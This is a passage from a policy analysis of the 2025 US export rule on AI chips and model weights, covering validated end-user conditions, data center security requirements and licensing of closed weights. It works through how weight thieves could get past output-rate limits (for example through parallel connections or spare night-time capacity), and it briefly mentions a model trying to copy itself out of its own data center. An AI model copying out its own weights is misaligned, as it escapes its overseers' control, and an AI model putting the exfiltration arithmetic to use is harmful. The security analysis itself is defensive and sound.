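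Paragraph 3 first required applicants to follow American rules on outbound investment, which restrict American investment in certain Chinese technology companies, including some that work on AI and chips. BIS applied these rules to the whole corporate group as if its members were American. If a sovereign wealth fund owned the data center company, the fund itself might have had to give up or avoid investments that were legal in its own country. The company would have needed the fund's agreement and could not have compelled it.

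Applicants also had to show that they had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on advanced chips and certain advanced network equipment from companies headquartered in tier 3. They had to show the same for equipment and services on a US Federal Communications Commission list that includes products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. One danger was that a supplier could use network equipment to spy on a data center or shut it down. The condition also reduced demand for Chinese AI chips, since an operator could not use Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's.

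The October 2024 version was much broader. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to submit a plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Hardly any data center could have done this, because China makes so many ordinary cables, fans and power supplies. The narrower 2025 condition was more realistic for a new building.

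The dependency requirement could still have been very expensive for an applicant that was also a telecommunications company. For this requirement, BIS defined the VEU to include its parents and subsidiaries, so a Huawei mobile network belonging to the same group might have disqualified a data center with no Huawei equipment. BIS also did not define "dependency," so an applicant could not tell whether it had to replace every old Huawei router or only show that the data center would work without them.

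Applicants also had to notify the US government of joint ventures with companies from tier 3 or with parties on American restricted lists, and to report any shares or debts that such parties held in them. This was meant to reveal investors who might gain influence over an operator or access to its technology. BIS exempted holdings under 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 percent of the shares. Investors can quickly buy that much on a stock exchange, often through a fund or bank that holds the shares in its own name. An applicant could report the investors it knew about but would have struggled to certify that the list was complete.

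The exemption applied only to companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a tier 1 country. Private companies and those listed in Kuala Lumpur, Abu Dhabi or São Paulo had to report holdings of any size, though private companies would usually know their owners.

Applicants had to disclose investments and, under paragraph 13, have no foreign ownership, control or influence related to a tier 3 country. BIS took this second test from the rules for American contractors that handle classified information. It added the applicant's finances, its record of export violations and any counterintelligence concerns about its owners and managers, along with "any other factor" that might let foreign interests control the company in a worrying way.

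This paragraph let BIS reject a company that was formally Emirati or Malaysian but took instructions from Beijing. However, BIS did not say whether a 3 percent Chinese shareholder with no board seat, or a large loan from a Chinese bank, would be a problem. Its counterintelligence test mentioned links to nationals of tier 3 countries as well as to their governments. Tier 3 included Lebanon, so a Gulf company with Lebanese senior managers might have had to explain their family and business contacts at home. Judging influence case by case makes sense because it is hard to reduce to a percentage, but applicants could not find out whether they would pass until they had restructured their ownership and applied.

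### Resale, customers and chip counts

Paragraph 4 prohibited an approved VEU from transferring its chips without permission to companies located or headquartered in tier 3, to people working for parties on several American restricted lists, or to employees of tier 3 governments. This guarded against an approved operator supplying smugglers. A company could comply fairly easily by keeping its chips. If it sold used equipment, it had to judge every buyer, because the paragraph also covered anyone "presenting a high risk of facilitating diversion".

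Paragraph 9 was harder because it concerned how the controlled items were used. The VEU had to ensure that nobody used them to support the military or intelligence services of a tier 3 country, or to enable human rights abuses and "repression of democracy". BIS gave censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data as examples. The October 2022 controls had reflected a concern about surveillance, and this condition extended that concern to an operator's customers in any country.

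BIS made the operator responsible for the result, even if it had made a reasonable effort. A cloud company can check who its customers are and how much computing power they rent, but it often cannot see what they are computing, and many customers pay for that privacy. The host government might have been its most difficult customer. If a police force rented chips to analyze video from public cameras, the operator would have had to decide whether the surveillance was "arbitrary or unlawful", perhaps in a country whose laws allowed it. The company could have damaged its standing at home by refusing the contract, or lost its VEU status by accepting it.

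Paragraph 10 required VEUs to report every 1 February and 1 August how many chips they had bought, moved and installed, and to account for any that had failed, disappeared or been resold. BIS could compare these reports with exporters' records to look for missing chips. This was probably the easiest of the major conditions to meet, because companies usually keep track of equipment worth tens of thousands of dollars per unit.

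BIS asked VEUs to report the chips installed in data centers everywhere except Macau, Country Group D:5 and "countries not listed" in tier 1. Read literally, this left out tier 2, where BIS most wanted to detect diversion. The omission was probably a mistake, because a second part of the same paragraph of the rule asked for a breakdown that included tier 2. VEUs also had to send a separate inventory report every 15 January and 15 July, which meant four reports a year on largely the same chips.

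The 2025 rule required more information about chips but less about customers. The October 2024 version of BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* required every approved data center to list its customers twice a year and describe how they were using its computing power. The 2025 rule kept the list only for national VEUs and dropped the description of use. A global cloud company has so many customers that a full list might have been of little value, but a count of chips would not have shown whether Chinese companies were renting them.

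Paragraph 11 required VEUs to monitor their own compliance, report any failure to meet any requirement at any time, keep records for five years and let BIS audit their records and facilities. A company that monitored itself strictly might have often reported minor lapses and so appeared less compliant than a less careful company that reported none. Audits could have corrected this impression if BIS had enough staff to visit sites around the world.

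### Agreements between governments, and revocation

Paragraph 1 required applicants to have either a track record of meeting security standards, obeying American export law and respecting human rights, or a "credible plan" to do so. A new company could therefore qualify in principle, though BIS gave no test for whether a plan was credible. An applicant with several years of clean audits would have found it much easier to win a unanimous vote from four departments.

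No tier 2 company could meet all the conditions by itself, because paragraph 12 made national status depend on an arrangement between the applicant's government and the United States. Such an arrangement could help American officials with inspections and give them some assurance that the host government would not seize the chips or pass them on, but a company could do little to bring one about. The Malaysian company might have spent two years improving its security, removing Chinese equipment and reorganizing its ownership, and then found that the American and Malaysian governments were not negotiating an arrangement.

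BIS was also inconsistent about whether it needed an agreement in every case. Paragraph 12 required one, but the main text of the regulation said only that BIS "may" seek assurances before granting national status. Paragraph 12 also referred to the applicant's own government, while the main text referred to the government of the country where the data center would be. For a Malaysian company building in Thailand, it was unclear whether BIS wanted an agreement with Malaysia, Thailand or both.

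If either government ended the agreement, BIS could revoke the status of national VEUs and bar universal VEUs from using their approval in that country. A company might therefore lose its status because of a trade dispute unrelated to its own conduct. Lenders would have had to consider this risk before financing a data center that cost billions of dollars and needed new chips every few years.

Under paragraph 19, BIS could revoke a violator's validated end user status in one country or worldwide. It could also refuse the violator further chip allocations and export licenses, and seek other penalties under American law. The paragraph did not require a company that lost its status to return chips it had already installed. BIS's leverage came mainly from its power to block future shipments, which would have mattered much more to an operator that was still expanding than to one that had all the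 chips it wanted.

### Whether BIS approved anyone

In its October 2024 Federal Register notice, BIS estimated that the new data center program would bring in only ten applications. The notice also reprinted the official list of validated end users (VEUs), which named eleven companies, ten in China and one in India. All of them, including chipmakers such as Samsung and SK hynix, held the older, general authorization. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024), a law firm's summary, confirms that BIS had not publicly named any data center VEUs at that point, and notes that the general program dated from 2007. A list of only eleven companies after seventeen years suggests that the government had never used this kind of approval widely.

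The 2025 rule changed the application process and added Supplement No. 10, but it added no names to the list of validated end users. BIS had therefore probably not publicly approved any data center operator under the October 2024 program by the time it announced the 2025 rule. It could have added one in the three and a half months between the two, and the rule could have left that entry unchanged, but that would have been fast for a committee that needed a unanimous vote and assurances from a foreign government.

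It is harder to be certain about the period after January 2025, because BIS could give a company an approval letter before updating the public list, and the committee's procedures called for publishing approvals but not applications or refusals. Companies also had little reason to apply after the May 2025 announcement, because they would have had to certify that they met conditions BIS had already promised to rescind.

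## Securing the building, the network, the shipments and the staff

A company seeking VEU status also had to secure its data centers under paragraphs 14 to 18 of Supplement No. 10. Paragraph 14 covered buildings and general computer security, paragraph 15 covered security specific to AI, and paragraph 18 covered staff. These three paragraphs had a later deadline, 15 January 2026. BIS also applied them to sites that stored controlled model weights under the AIA license exception, even if the sites' operators were not VEUs. Paragraphs 16 and 17, on shipping and disposal, applied only to VEUs and did not have the later deadline.

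Most of the American standards BIS cited were written for other purposes, such as approving cloud services for federal agencies or building rooms for secret intelligence work.

### The general security plan

An operator would have started with NIST 800-53, because it affects almost everything else. It is a catalogue of security measures, called controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another part of the Commerce Department. The controls range from login rules to backup power, and organizations choose a set based on how much harm a failure could cause. FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government agencies, has its own sets. The strictest, FedRAMP High, contains roughly 400 controls and is meant for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as those used by emergency services.

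BIS required data centers to comply with NIST 800-53 in a way "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". It did not specify which revision, but Coalfire, which sells security assessments, took it to mean Revision 5. BIS did not require FedRAMP approval, so a Malaysian company with no American government customers could still comply.

BIS then named nine more controls.

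| Control | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Give people access to systems according to their jobs |
| AT-2(1) | Train staff with practical exercises, such as simulated phishing emails |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the building's physical defenses |
| CM-7(4) | Keep a list of banned software and block it |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with special privileges install software |
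| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center to detect and respond to attacks |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances at all hours |
| PM-3 | Set aside money and staff for security |
| PS-7 | Hold contractors and other outside workers to the same security rules |

The break-in tests, the operations center and the permanent guards would have added the most protection. At least two of the other controls would have added little, because PS-7 is already part of FedRAMP High and CM-7(4) is weaker than a control in the same set that allows only approved software.

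Under paragraph 14, operators also had to analyze who might attack them, where they were vulnerable, how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. This let them adapt their defenses to the site. For example, a data center beside a public road might need stronger vehicle barriers than one inside a guarded industrial park.

### The building

BIS took three building requirements, for outer walls, emergency exits and burglar alarms, from the Defense Department's Unified Facilities Criteria (2023) for secure rooms where officials handle closely held intelligence.

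The provision BIS cited on walls was an odd choice. It explains how builders may depart from the wall designs suggested in another government document, for example by using thicker studs in a tall wall. Much of it concerns soundproofing. At the basic sound rating, people outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, which protects a secret briefing but does little for servers. BIS did not cite the preceding paragraph of the Unified Facilities Criteria, which would have been more useful. It requires walls to run from the true floor to the true ceiling, so that nobody can crawl in above the ceiling panels.

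The other two provisions were clearer. Emergency exits could have no handles or locks on the outside, and needed a 24-hour alarm and a deadbolt approved by the US government. The intrusion alarm had to cover doors and any other opening large enough for a person, with motion sensors inside. The standard assumes that the building is on a military base and requires the alarm to work with the base's monitoring center, so a private operator would have had to use its own monitoring center.

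BIS sensibly left out the military standard's ban on cameras inside the secure area, since commercial data centers rely on them. It also left out measures against electronic eavesdropping, in which a spy picks up faint signals from equipment. The standard allows windows that do not open, but BIS banned all windows in "server core areas". Few operators would have minded, since server halls rarely need daylight.

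Operators also needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response time. Those that chose sensors would still have needed guards at entrances under control PE-3(3). BIS did not say who had to respond, or whether the 15 minutes ended when someone answered the alarm or when guards reached the intruder.

A 15-minute response is probably fast enough to prevent a large theft of chips. A server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms, so intruders could not remove many in that time. Model weights are easier to take. An intruder who found one terabyte of unencrypted weights could copy them to a drive at 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. The building requirements could delay such a thief, but the operator would also need encryption and strict limits on access.

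Paragraph 14 also required hardware and software to "detect and defeat" tampering. An operator can detect some tampering by putting seals on its racks and checking that each machine runs only code signed by its maker. Defeating it depends more on the chip's design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models, warns that such features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed. A data center company that bought finished H100s in 2025 could not have added them.

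### Protecting model weights on the network

Paragraph 15 first required operators to follow every best practice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The sheet cites goals set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps companies defend their networks, and operators also had to follow CISA's recommended actions for each of those goals. The NSA's advice covers protecting the network around a model, controlling access to its weights and watching for unusual behavior. The NSA wrote it for organizations to adapt to their own circumstances, so an assessor would have had to decide when departing from a recommendation counted as failing the requirement.

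Operators also had to keep usage logs, including records of API requests and of fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further. These logs could help an operator notice a customer sending millions of unusual requests to copy a model's abilities, and could help investigators after a theft. BIS did not say whether the logs had to include customers' questions and the model's answers. Recording only who used the model, when and how much would have protected privacy better but revealed less about misuse.

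Controlled model weights had to stay on dedicated storage devices that no other organization used. Cloud companies usually save money by storing several customers' data on the same equipment, but a flaw in the software separating them could expose one customer's data to another. Dedicated devices remove that risk for stored weights. But a model has to be loaded into the memory of AI chips before it can run, and BIS did not say whether those chips also had to be dedicated to it.

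### The limit on output rate

BIS also required operators to limit how fast data could leave any system with access to the weights. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, according to the research organization RAND (2024). A thief who has broken into the network still has to get all that data out, and a slow connection gives the operator time to notice.

The shortest time in which someone could copy the weights is

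copying time = size of the weights ÷ output rate

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 10^12 bytes, or one terabyte. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so a thief could copy the model in that time at only

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is 63 kilobytes per second, or about half a megabit. A home internet connection is usually much faster.

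Any busy AI service sends out data faster than this threshold. According to RAND, models process text in pieces called tokens, and three words make about four tokens. A token of English text is therefore about four bytes. At 50 tokens per second, each answer uses 200 bytes per second, so about 320 simultaneous answers would reach the threshold.

| Simultaneous answers | Output rate | Time to send one terabyte |
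|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 kilobytes per second | 19 months |
| 320 | 64 kilobytes per second | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 2 megabytes per second | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 20 megabytes per second | 14 hours |

The threshold rises in proportion to the model's size. A ten-terabyte model could support about 3,200 simultaneous answers before reaching the threshold, which is still few for a popular service. Thieves could also compress the trillion-weight model into a 4-bit copy that would be half the size and might work nearly as well, so a cautious operator would have used the smaller size in its calculation.

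An operator had to determine the output rate each connection needed for its legitimate purpose, then monitor the output and make it impossible to exceed that rate. If someone could extract the weights through the connection in six months or less, the operator could still allow access, but only through "a narrow, well-defined API", which it had to review and secure against attempts to extract the model. Customers using such an API cannot request the file containing the weights.

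A commercial chatbot could therefore have continued almost unchanged. The rule would have affected engineers and researchers more, because they often work directly on the machines that hold a model. An ordinary remote login can transfer a file much faster than 63 kilobytes per second, so the operator would have had to slow that connection or replace it with tools that allowed only specific tasks. Sending a new model to a second data center would also have needed a special tool, because moving one terabyte in an hour requires about 278 megabytes per second.

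BIS wrote the six-month test to apply to each connection separately, so ten connections of 60 kilobytes per second would all have passed. A thief who used all ten could have copied the terabyte in 19 days. Limiting the total output of the system holding the weights would have prevented this.

A limit is also less useful on a busy service, because the operator has to set it high enough for peak demand. If a service has a limit of 20 megabytes per second but uses only half of that at night, a thief could use the other half to copy the weights in about 28 hours. To catch the theft, the operator would have to notice that the extra traffic was not going to customers.

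RAND interviewed more than 30 security and AI specialists and reported a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal service, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic later announced, in May 2025, that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that held its model weights, which shows that at least a preliminary version is practical for a large developer. The calculation above suggests that limits can work well on connections that need little output, such as those for administrators, but that a service with 100,000 users at once depends much more on a secure API.

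BIS also wanted operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training". It gave these techniques and the weights the highest federal rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning that operators had to protect them from theft, alteration and loss. But the same defenses do not suit both. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation or learn them by looking at a screen. An output limit cannot prevent that. Protecting the weights from loss was also in tension with protecting them from theft, because operators prevent loss by making backups, and every backup is another copy to guard.

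### Shipments and disposal

Paragraph 16 required each VEU to agree on a shipment security plan with the chip supplier, use vetted shipping companies and keep a record of everyone who handled the goods. The VEU also had to protect the packages against theft and tampering, then inspect and count the chips on arrival.

For the Malaysian company's 10,000 H100s, this could mean recording every serial number at the factory, sealing the crates and checking the numbers again near Kuala Lumpur. These checks would reveal missing chips and could reveal substituted ones, but they would be less likely to reveal a small change hidden inside a chip. The operator would need the manufacturer's help to find that.

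VEUs had 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering to BIS. A thief could move a crate of chips through several countries in that time. Many companies would report a theft to the police and their insurers at once, so they could probably have told BIS within a day or two. BIS could have asked for an immediate warning followed by a full report, though it may have wanted to give companies time to distinguish a theft from a shipping error.

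The shipment plan also covered chips only until they arrived. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommended technology for checking where chips are, arguing that it could make enforcement simpler and more effective while protecting privacy. Such checks would have complemented paragraph 16, since an operator could receive every chip as planned and sell some a month later.

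Paragraph 17 required operators to have a verifiable way to clear and dispose of old chips. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents without power, so a discarded chip is unlikely to contain a model. The greater concern is its computing power, because an H100 will still be in the most tightly controlled class when its owner replaces it with something faster. BIS therefore required disposal procedures to prevent old chips from helping anyone exceed the limits on computing power. Destroying the chips would have been easiest to verify, but it would have wasted equipment that a university or hospital could still use. Discarded storage drives are more likely to contain model weights, and operators had to erase or destroy those under the general controls in NIST 800-53.

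### Staff and insider threats

An operator had to plan how to vet everyone with access to its data centers or the related computer systems. BIS required it to check anyone who could enter a data center without an escort against US sanctions lists and to examine their work history. The operator was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a tier 3 country, or for a company on certain US restricted lists. People who had worked for other companies headquartered in tier 3 countries needed extra vetting for continuing ties or obligations.

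These checks concerned past employers and did not mention nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had worked only for Malaysian companies could qualify. This was fairer than excluding whole nationalities, and probably easier to reconcile with laws against discrimination. But the ban on former government employees was very broad. It excluded a Malaysian who had once worked for a Chinese ministry, and because it had no time limit and no exception for junior or compulsory service, it would also have covered a Russian engineer who had served as a conscript 20 years earlier and then emigrated.

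BIS required the sanctions and employment checks only for unescorted entry, so they also missed some of the people best placed to steal a model. A network administrator working from home might be able to reach the weights without entering the building. The operator's vetting plan had to include this person, but it did not have to apply those checks to them. An operator could have closed the gap by using the same checks for everyone, and many probably would have done so for simplicity.

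Vetting cannot catch an employee who becomes disloyal later, for example because of debt or threats to relatives abroad, so BIS also required a program, based on a CISA guide, to detect and manage insider threats. Such a program might flag an engineer who suddenly downloads files unrelated to his work, and give colleagues a way to report concerns. Paragraph 18 did not limit how many people could access the weights, or require two people to approve a sensitive action.

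Private companies may not be able to vet people well enough to keep out foreign spies. An employer can check references and public records, but it usually cannot see what intelligence services know about an applicant. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with interviews for the most sensitive jobs, but say it is an open question whether companies can do this without government help. Vetting would have been harder for an operator in Malaysia, who might have needed help from both the Malaysian and US governments.

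### Cost, time and assessors

BIS did not estimate what these measures would cost. It estimated only the rule's paperwork burden, and expected about 800 additional submissions that would take an hour and a half or less on average.

Cloud companies commonly spend a year or more, and millions of dollars, on their first FedRAMP High approval. A VEU would have avoided part of this work, because it did not need a federal agency's sponsorship or FedRAMP's own review. A large American cloud company that already served the US government could have reused much of its system. A new company would have had to hire a security team, build an operations center and document hundreds of controls. The year that BIS allowed was probably enough for the large company but tight for the new one, especially if it also had to alter a building.

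The expense looks more reasonable next to the price of the chips. Anthropic's estimate for a maximum LPP order implies a price of about $23,500 per H100. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost $235 million, so a $5 million security program would add about 2 percent. Permanent guards and security staff would add more each year. The burden would have been heavier for a small site that used a few servers to run a closed model for local customers, because it had to meet the requirements in the same three paragraphs as a huge data center.

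An independent assessor had to confirm every year that the operator met the NIST requirements, so BIS did not have to rely only on the company's word, although operators normally choose and pay their assessors. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. A new assessor in Malaysia would have had little chance to gain that experience locally, so most of the work would probably have gone to established American firms.

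Those firms could have sent people abroad and reviewed many documents remotely. A few assessors could have handled the ten applications that BIS had expected under the 2024 program. The 2025 rule would have increased demand, because a universal VEU might have had dozens of sites and sites storing model weights also needed assessments. A shortage of assessors was therefore more likely if the program succeeded. BIS could have eased it by accepting assessors approved by allied governments, but the rule did not provide for this.

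### How the conditions compare with other standards

RAND's 2024 report described five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers each could stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attacks, and SL3 major criminal groups and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

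BIS did not say which level it wanted. The table shows where RAND first included some of the same measures.

| Measure | RAND's level | BIS's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Yes |
| Access to weights only through restricted software | SL3 | Only if extraction could take six months or less |
| Insider threat program | SL3 | Yes |
| Break-in tests of the building | SL3 | Yes |
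| FedRAMP High | SL4 | Yes, without formal approval |
| Limits on output rate | SL4, enforced by hardware | Yes, by any effective method |
| Encryption of weights while in use | SL4, when available | Not mentioned |
| Fully isolated network for weights | SL5, except for copies serving customers | No |

The conditions were therefore a mixture of SL3 and SL4. A site that met them would not necessarily have reached SL4, because RAND also requires all the measures from lower levels and warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. The output limit illustrates the difference, because an attacker who controls a system can turn off a limit set in software but not one built into separate hardware.

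BIS was worried about China, and its conditions were probably too weak to stop China's best hackers, who belong in the categories that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. But BIS could not have demanded much more in January 2025. RAND had concluded a few months earlier that SL5 was "currently not possible", and its experts disagreed widely about what SL4 required. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. If the guess was right, BIS was asking foreign sites for better security than many developers had at home. An American developer without VEU status could have kept the same weights in the United States without meeting any of these conditions.

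Proposals since then have been much stricter. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion.

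Like BIS, the group built its draft on NIST 800-53 and on American standards for secure intelligence rooms. But the draft would keep models on a network with no outside connection and physically limit how fast data could leave the area holding the weights. Larger transfers would require someone to carry an encrypted drive. The draft would also require shielding against electronic eavesdropping and two people for the most sensitive work. The group considers AI models a possible insider threat because a model might try to copy itself out, a danger Supplement No. 10 did not mention.

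A foreign data center could not have adopted this design unchanged. The draft is for developing models and using them inside a company, while BIS wanted American companies to be able to serve customers from data centers abroad. Customers cannot reach a model on a network with no outside connections. RAND also thought that running a public service at SL5 would need further research. The 2025 conditions were a compromise for commercial sites and would have needed regular revision as models became more valuable to thieves.

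### If the host government seized the site

Guards and alarms offer little protection against a government that sends police or soldiers to take over a data center. Paragraph 14 required procedures to "address and prevent" the seizure of chips, but BIS did not say what those procedures should be.

An operator could do more to protect the weights than the chips. It could keep the encryption keys in another country, so that officials who took the storage drives could not read them. It could also let staff abroad shut down the site and delete its models remotely. The host government might object to a foreign company having that power, especially if local hospitals or banks relied on the service. The operator would have to act before officials cut the connection or forced local employees to help them.

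Weights are harder to protect while a model is running, because the chips normally have to hold them in readable form. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the machine's owner from reading data in use. RAND considered it very promising in 2024 but not ready for production. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues wrote that vendors still did not claim their commercial versions could withstand physical attacks. A government that controlled the building would have the access and plenty of time to attempt such attacks.

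The chips would remain useful even if the operator deleted every model. At their full rated speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days, enough to train a model in the controlled class. A real training run would take longer, and the government would need skilled staff, electricity and spare parts. But it could probably find those more easily than another 10,000 chips.

The best defense against a government seizing a site was therefore political. A seizure would be obvious, and the United States could respond by cutting off chip shipments and imposing other penalties. National VEUs also needed an agreement between governments, which could help. These measures could deter a government that wanted more chips and good relations with Washington. They would offer much less protection in a war, or if a coup brought in a government that might not care about its predecessor's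 promises.

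## Deciding whether closed model weights could be stored abroad

Under the 2025 rule, BIS controlled closed model weights separately from chips, through ECCN 4E091, so a data center that met every security condition could still not be allowed to hold the best American models. A developer that wanted to keep a copy abroad would have worked through five questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
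| 1. Had the developer published the weights? | No license needed | Go to 2 |
| 2. Did training use 10^26 operations or more? | Go to 3 | No license needed under ECCN 4E091 |
| 3. Would matching the best open model take more operations than this model used? | No license needed | Go to 4 |
| 4. Was the site outside tier 3, and did the recipient have its headquarters or ultimate parent in tier 1? | Go to 5 | License needed, usually refused |
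| 5. Did the site meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10? | AIA applied, so no license application | License needed |

### Counting the operations

BIS counted the operations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, and in all later training, including fine-tuning. It left out the work of collecting and selecting the data. Its worked example, for a very simple model, gives a formula that developers also use for large ones:

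training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training examples

For a language model, the examples are tokens. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, two to produce an output and four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. Many newer models use only a small share of their weights for each token. Only the operations they perform count, so such a model can have a trillion weights and stay far below 10^26.

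A developer can also save computing power by training a new model on text written by a stronger one. To account for this, BIS required the developer to add the operations spent generating that data if more than 10 percent of the new model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. If the other model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations spent training that model. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a new model, a fifth of them on unpublished text from a closed model that had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The total would be at least 1.4 × 10^26, and the new model would need a license even though neither model had reached the threshold alone.

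A developer could easily avoid the 10 percent test by keeping the borrowed data at 9 percent or by publishing it, and would then have nothing to add.

### Open models and the exemptions they created

The control did not cover published weights, because American export rules do not cover published technology. BIS repeated this at the end of Supplement No. 10, where it wrote that none of the conditions prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American developer could therefore have published a model far above the threshold for anyone to download, but would have needed a license to send the same weights privately to a bank in Brazil.

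BIS could defend the gap as still theoretical because, in January 2025, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But it relied on developers' choices to keep the gap theoretical, and promised only to monitor the risks.

People who download an open model often train it further, and BIS did not want this to make the resulting model subject to control. It exempted models derived from published ones if the additional training stayed within a fixed number of operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. BIS gave the fixed number as 2 × 10^25 in its introduction to the rule, but the figure in the regulation is 2.5 × 10^25. The regulation's figure is binding and probably the intended one, since it is exactly 25 percent of 10^26.

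The wording also left some doubt about what the 25 percent referred to. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary, took it as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, which need not be the model being adapted. The question hardly mattered in January 2025, because users of an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could add another 5 × 10^25 and stay below the threshold without the allowance. The allowance would have mattered only for open models above about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

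Improvements in open models could also exempt closed models from the license requirement. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a better one was available for free. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that a closed model needed no license if it was less powerful than the best open model. The regulation itself used a different test, based on the number of operations used in training. A closed model was exempt if it had been trained with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open one on widely used benchmarks.

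Exporters could apply this test themselves, using guidance from BIS or opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify the model. BIS added that the number of operations should not fall as methods improved, so that a model that had become exempt would not need a license again.

### Who could receive the weights

The AIA license exception covered weights as well as chips, but on different terms. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in tier 1. The site could be in tier 1 or tier 2, but in either tier it had to meet the security conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18.

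The regulation's ownership test required a company to have its headquarters "or" its ultimate parent in tier 1, so a company based in Tokyo with a parent in Shanghai appeared to qualify. BIS clearly did not intend this, since it wrote in its introduction to the rule that AIA excluded any company with either one outside tier 1. But that stricter version would also have excluded an American company's subsidiary headquartered in Kuala Lumpur.

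The exception required little paperwork for weights. Neither the certificate that chip owners had to sign nor the duty to send BIS a copy applied to them. Although BIS wanted to know where advanced chips were, a developer using AIA could copy its best model to a dozen countries without telling BIS. BIS could have asked to see each site's annual security assessment, but only if it knew the site existed.

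Everyone else needed a license. BIS said in its introduction to the rule that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights, but a few paragraphs later it said it would presume approval for tier 1 destinations. The regulation itself set a presumption of denial for recipients based outside tier 1 and stated no policy for the rest. ArentFox Schiff read the policy as denial for everyone except tier 1 countries and companies, which fits most of the text. Under any of these versions, BIS would normally have refused a tier 2 company.

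Export law can also treat showing technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Without an exemption, an American AI lab would have needed a license before an Indian engineer in San Francisco could work with its newest weights. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in tier 1, but temporary contractors did not clearly qualify.

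### Models trained abroad

BIS used a new version of the foreign direct product rule to extend the control to closed models trained outside the United States. The new version treated a data center as a plant, its chips and servers as major components, and the weights as the product. If American export rules covered the chips, they also covered any model above the threshold trained there. Later training on other chips did not remove the model from American jurisdiction.

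A French developer that trained such a model near Paris on Nvidia chips could have used AIA to keep a copy at its own secure site in Brazil. To sell a copy to a Brazilian company, it would have needed a license from BIS, which would have presumed denial. A Malaysian developer could have kept a model it had trained in Malaysia, but it would have needed a license even to copy the weights to its own servers in Thailand.

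The provision would not have covered a model trained entirely on chips outside American jurisdiction. BIS believed that many foreign developers of advanced models depended on chips made with American technology, so the provision would probably have covered most of the models it was meant to cover. It also gave those developers a reason to look for other chips.

### Training and storage by approved operators

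Paragraphs 7 and 8 of Supplement No. 10 added limits for companies with VEU status. Under paragraph 7, a VEU needed permission from BIS to do any part of a covered model's training outside tier 1, or to rent out computing power for such training to a company based outside tier 1. Because the paragraph covered training "in whole or in part," a developer also needed permission to split one training run between Virginia and Malaysia.

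The VEU could fine-tune an existing covered model in Malaysia if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 10^26, enough to train a model at the threshold from scratch. BIS also let VEUs offer API access and rent out chips for running models, unless it later restricted the same services inside the United States.

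Paragraph 8 allowed a VEU to store covered weights outside tier 1 only at facilities owned or operated by tier 1 companies. A national VEU from Malaysia could have passed the interagency review, met all 19 conditions and owned 320,000 H100s, but it could not have stored a covered American model on them. Unlike paragraph 7, paragraph 8 did not include the phrase "without authorization from BIS". Read literally, it barred the storage even with a BIS license.

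Cloud companies without VEU status faced a weaker restriction. BIS publishes a list of red flags, or warning signs that a transaction may lead to an export violation, and in the 2025 rule it added a 28th. It applied when a cloud company provided computing power to train a covered model for a customer based outside tier 1. Such a customer receives the weights when training ends and can easily send them home. BIS told the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A company that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation.

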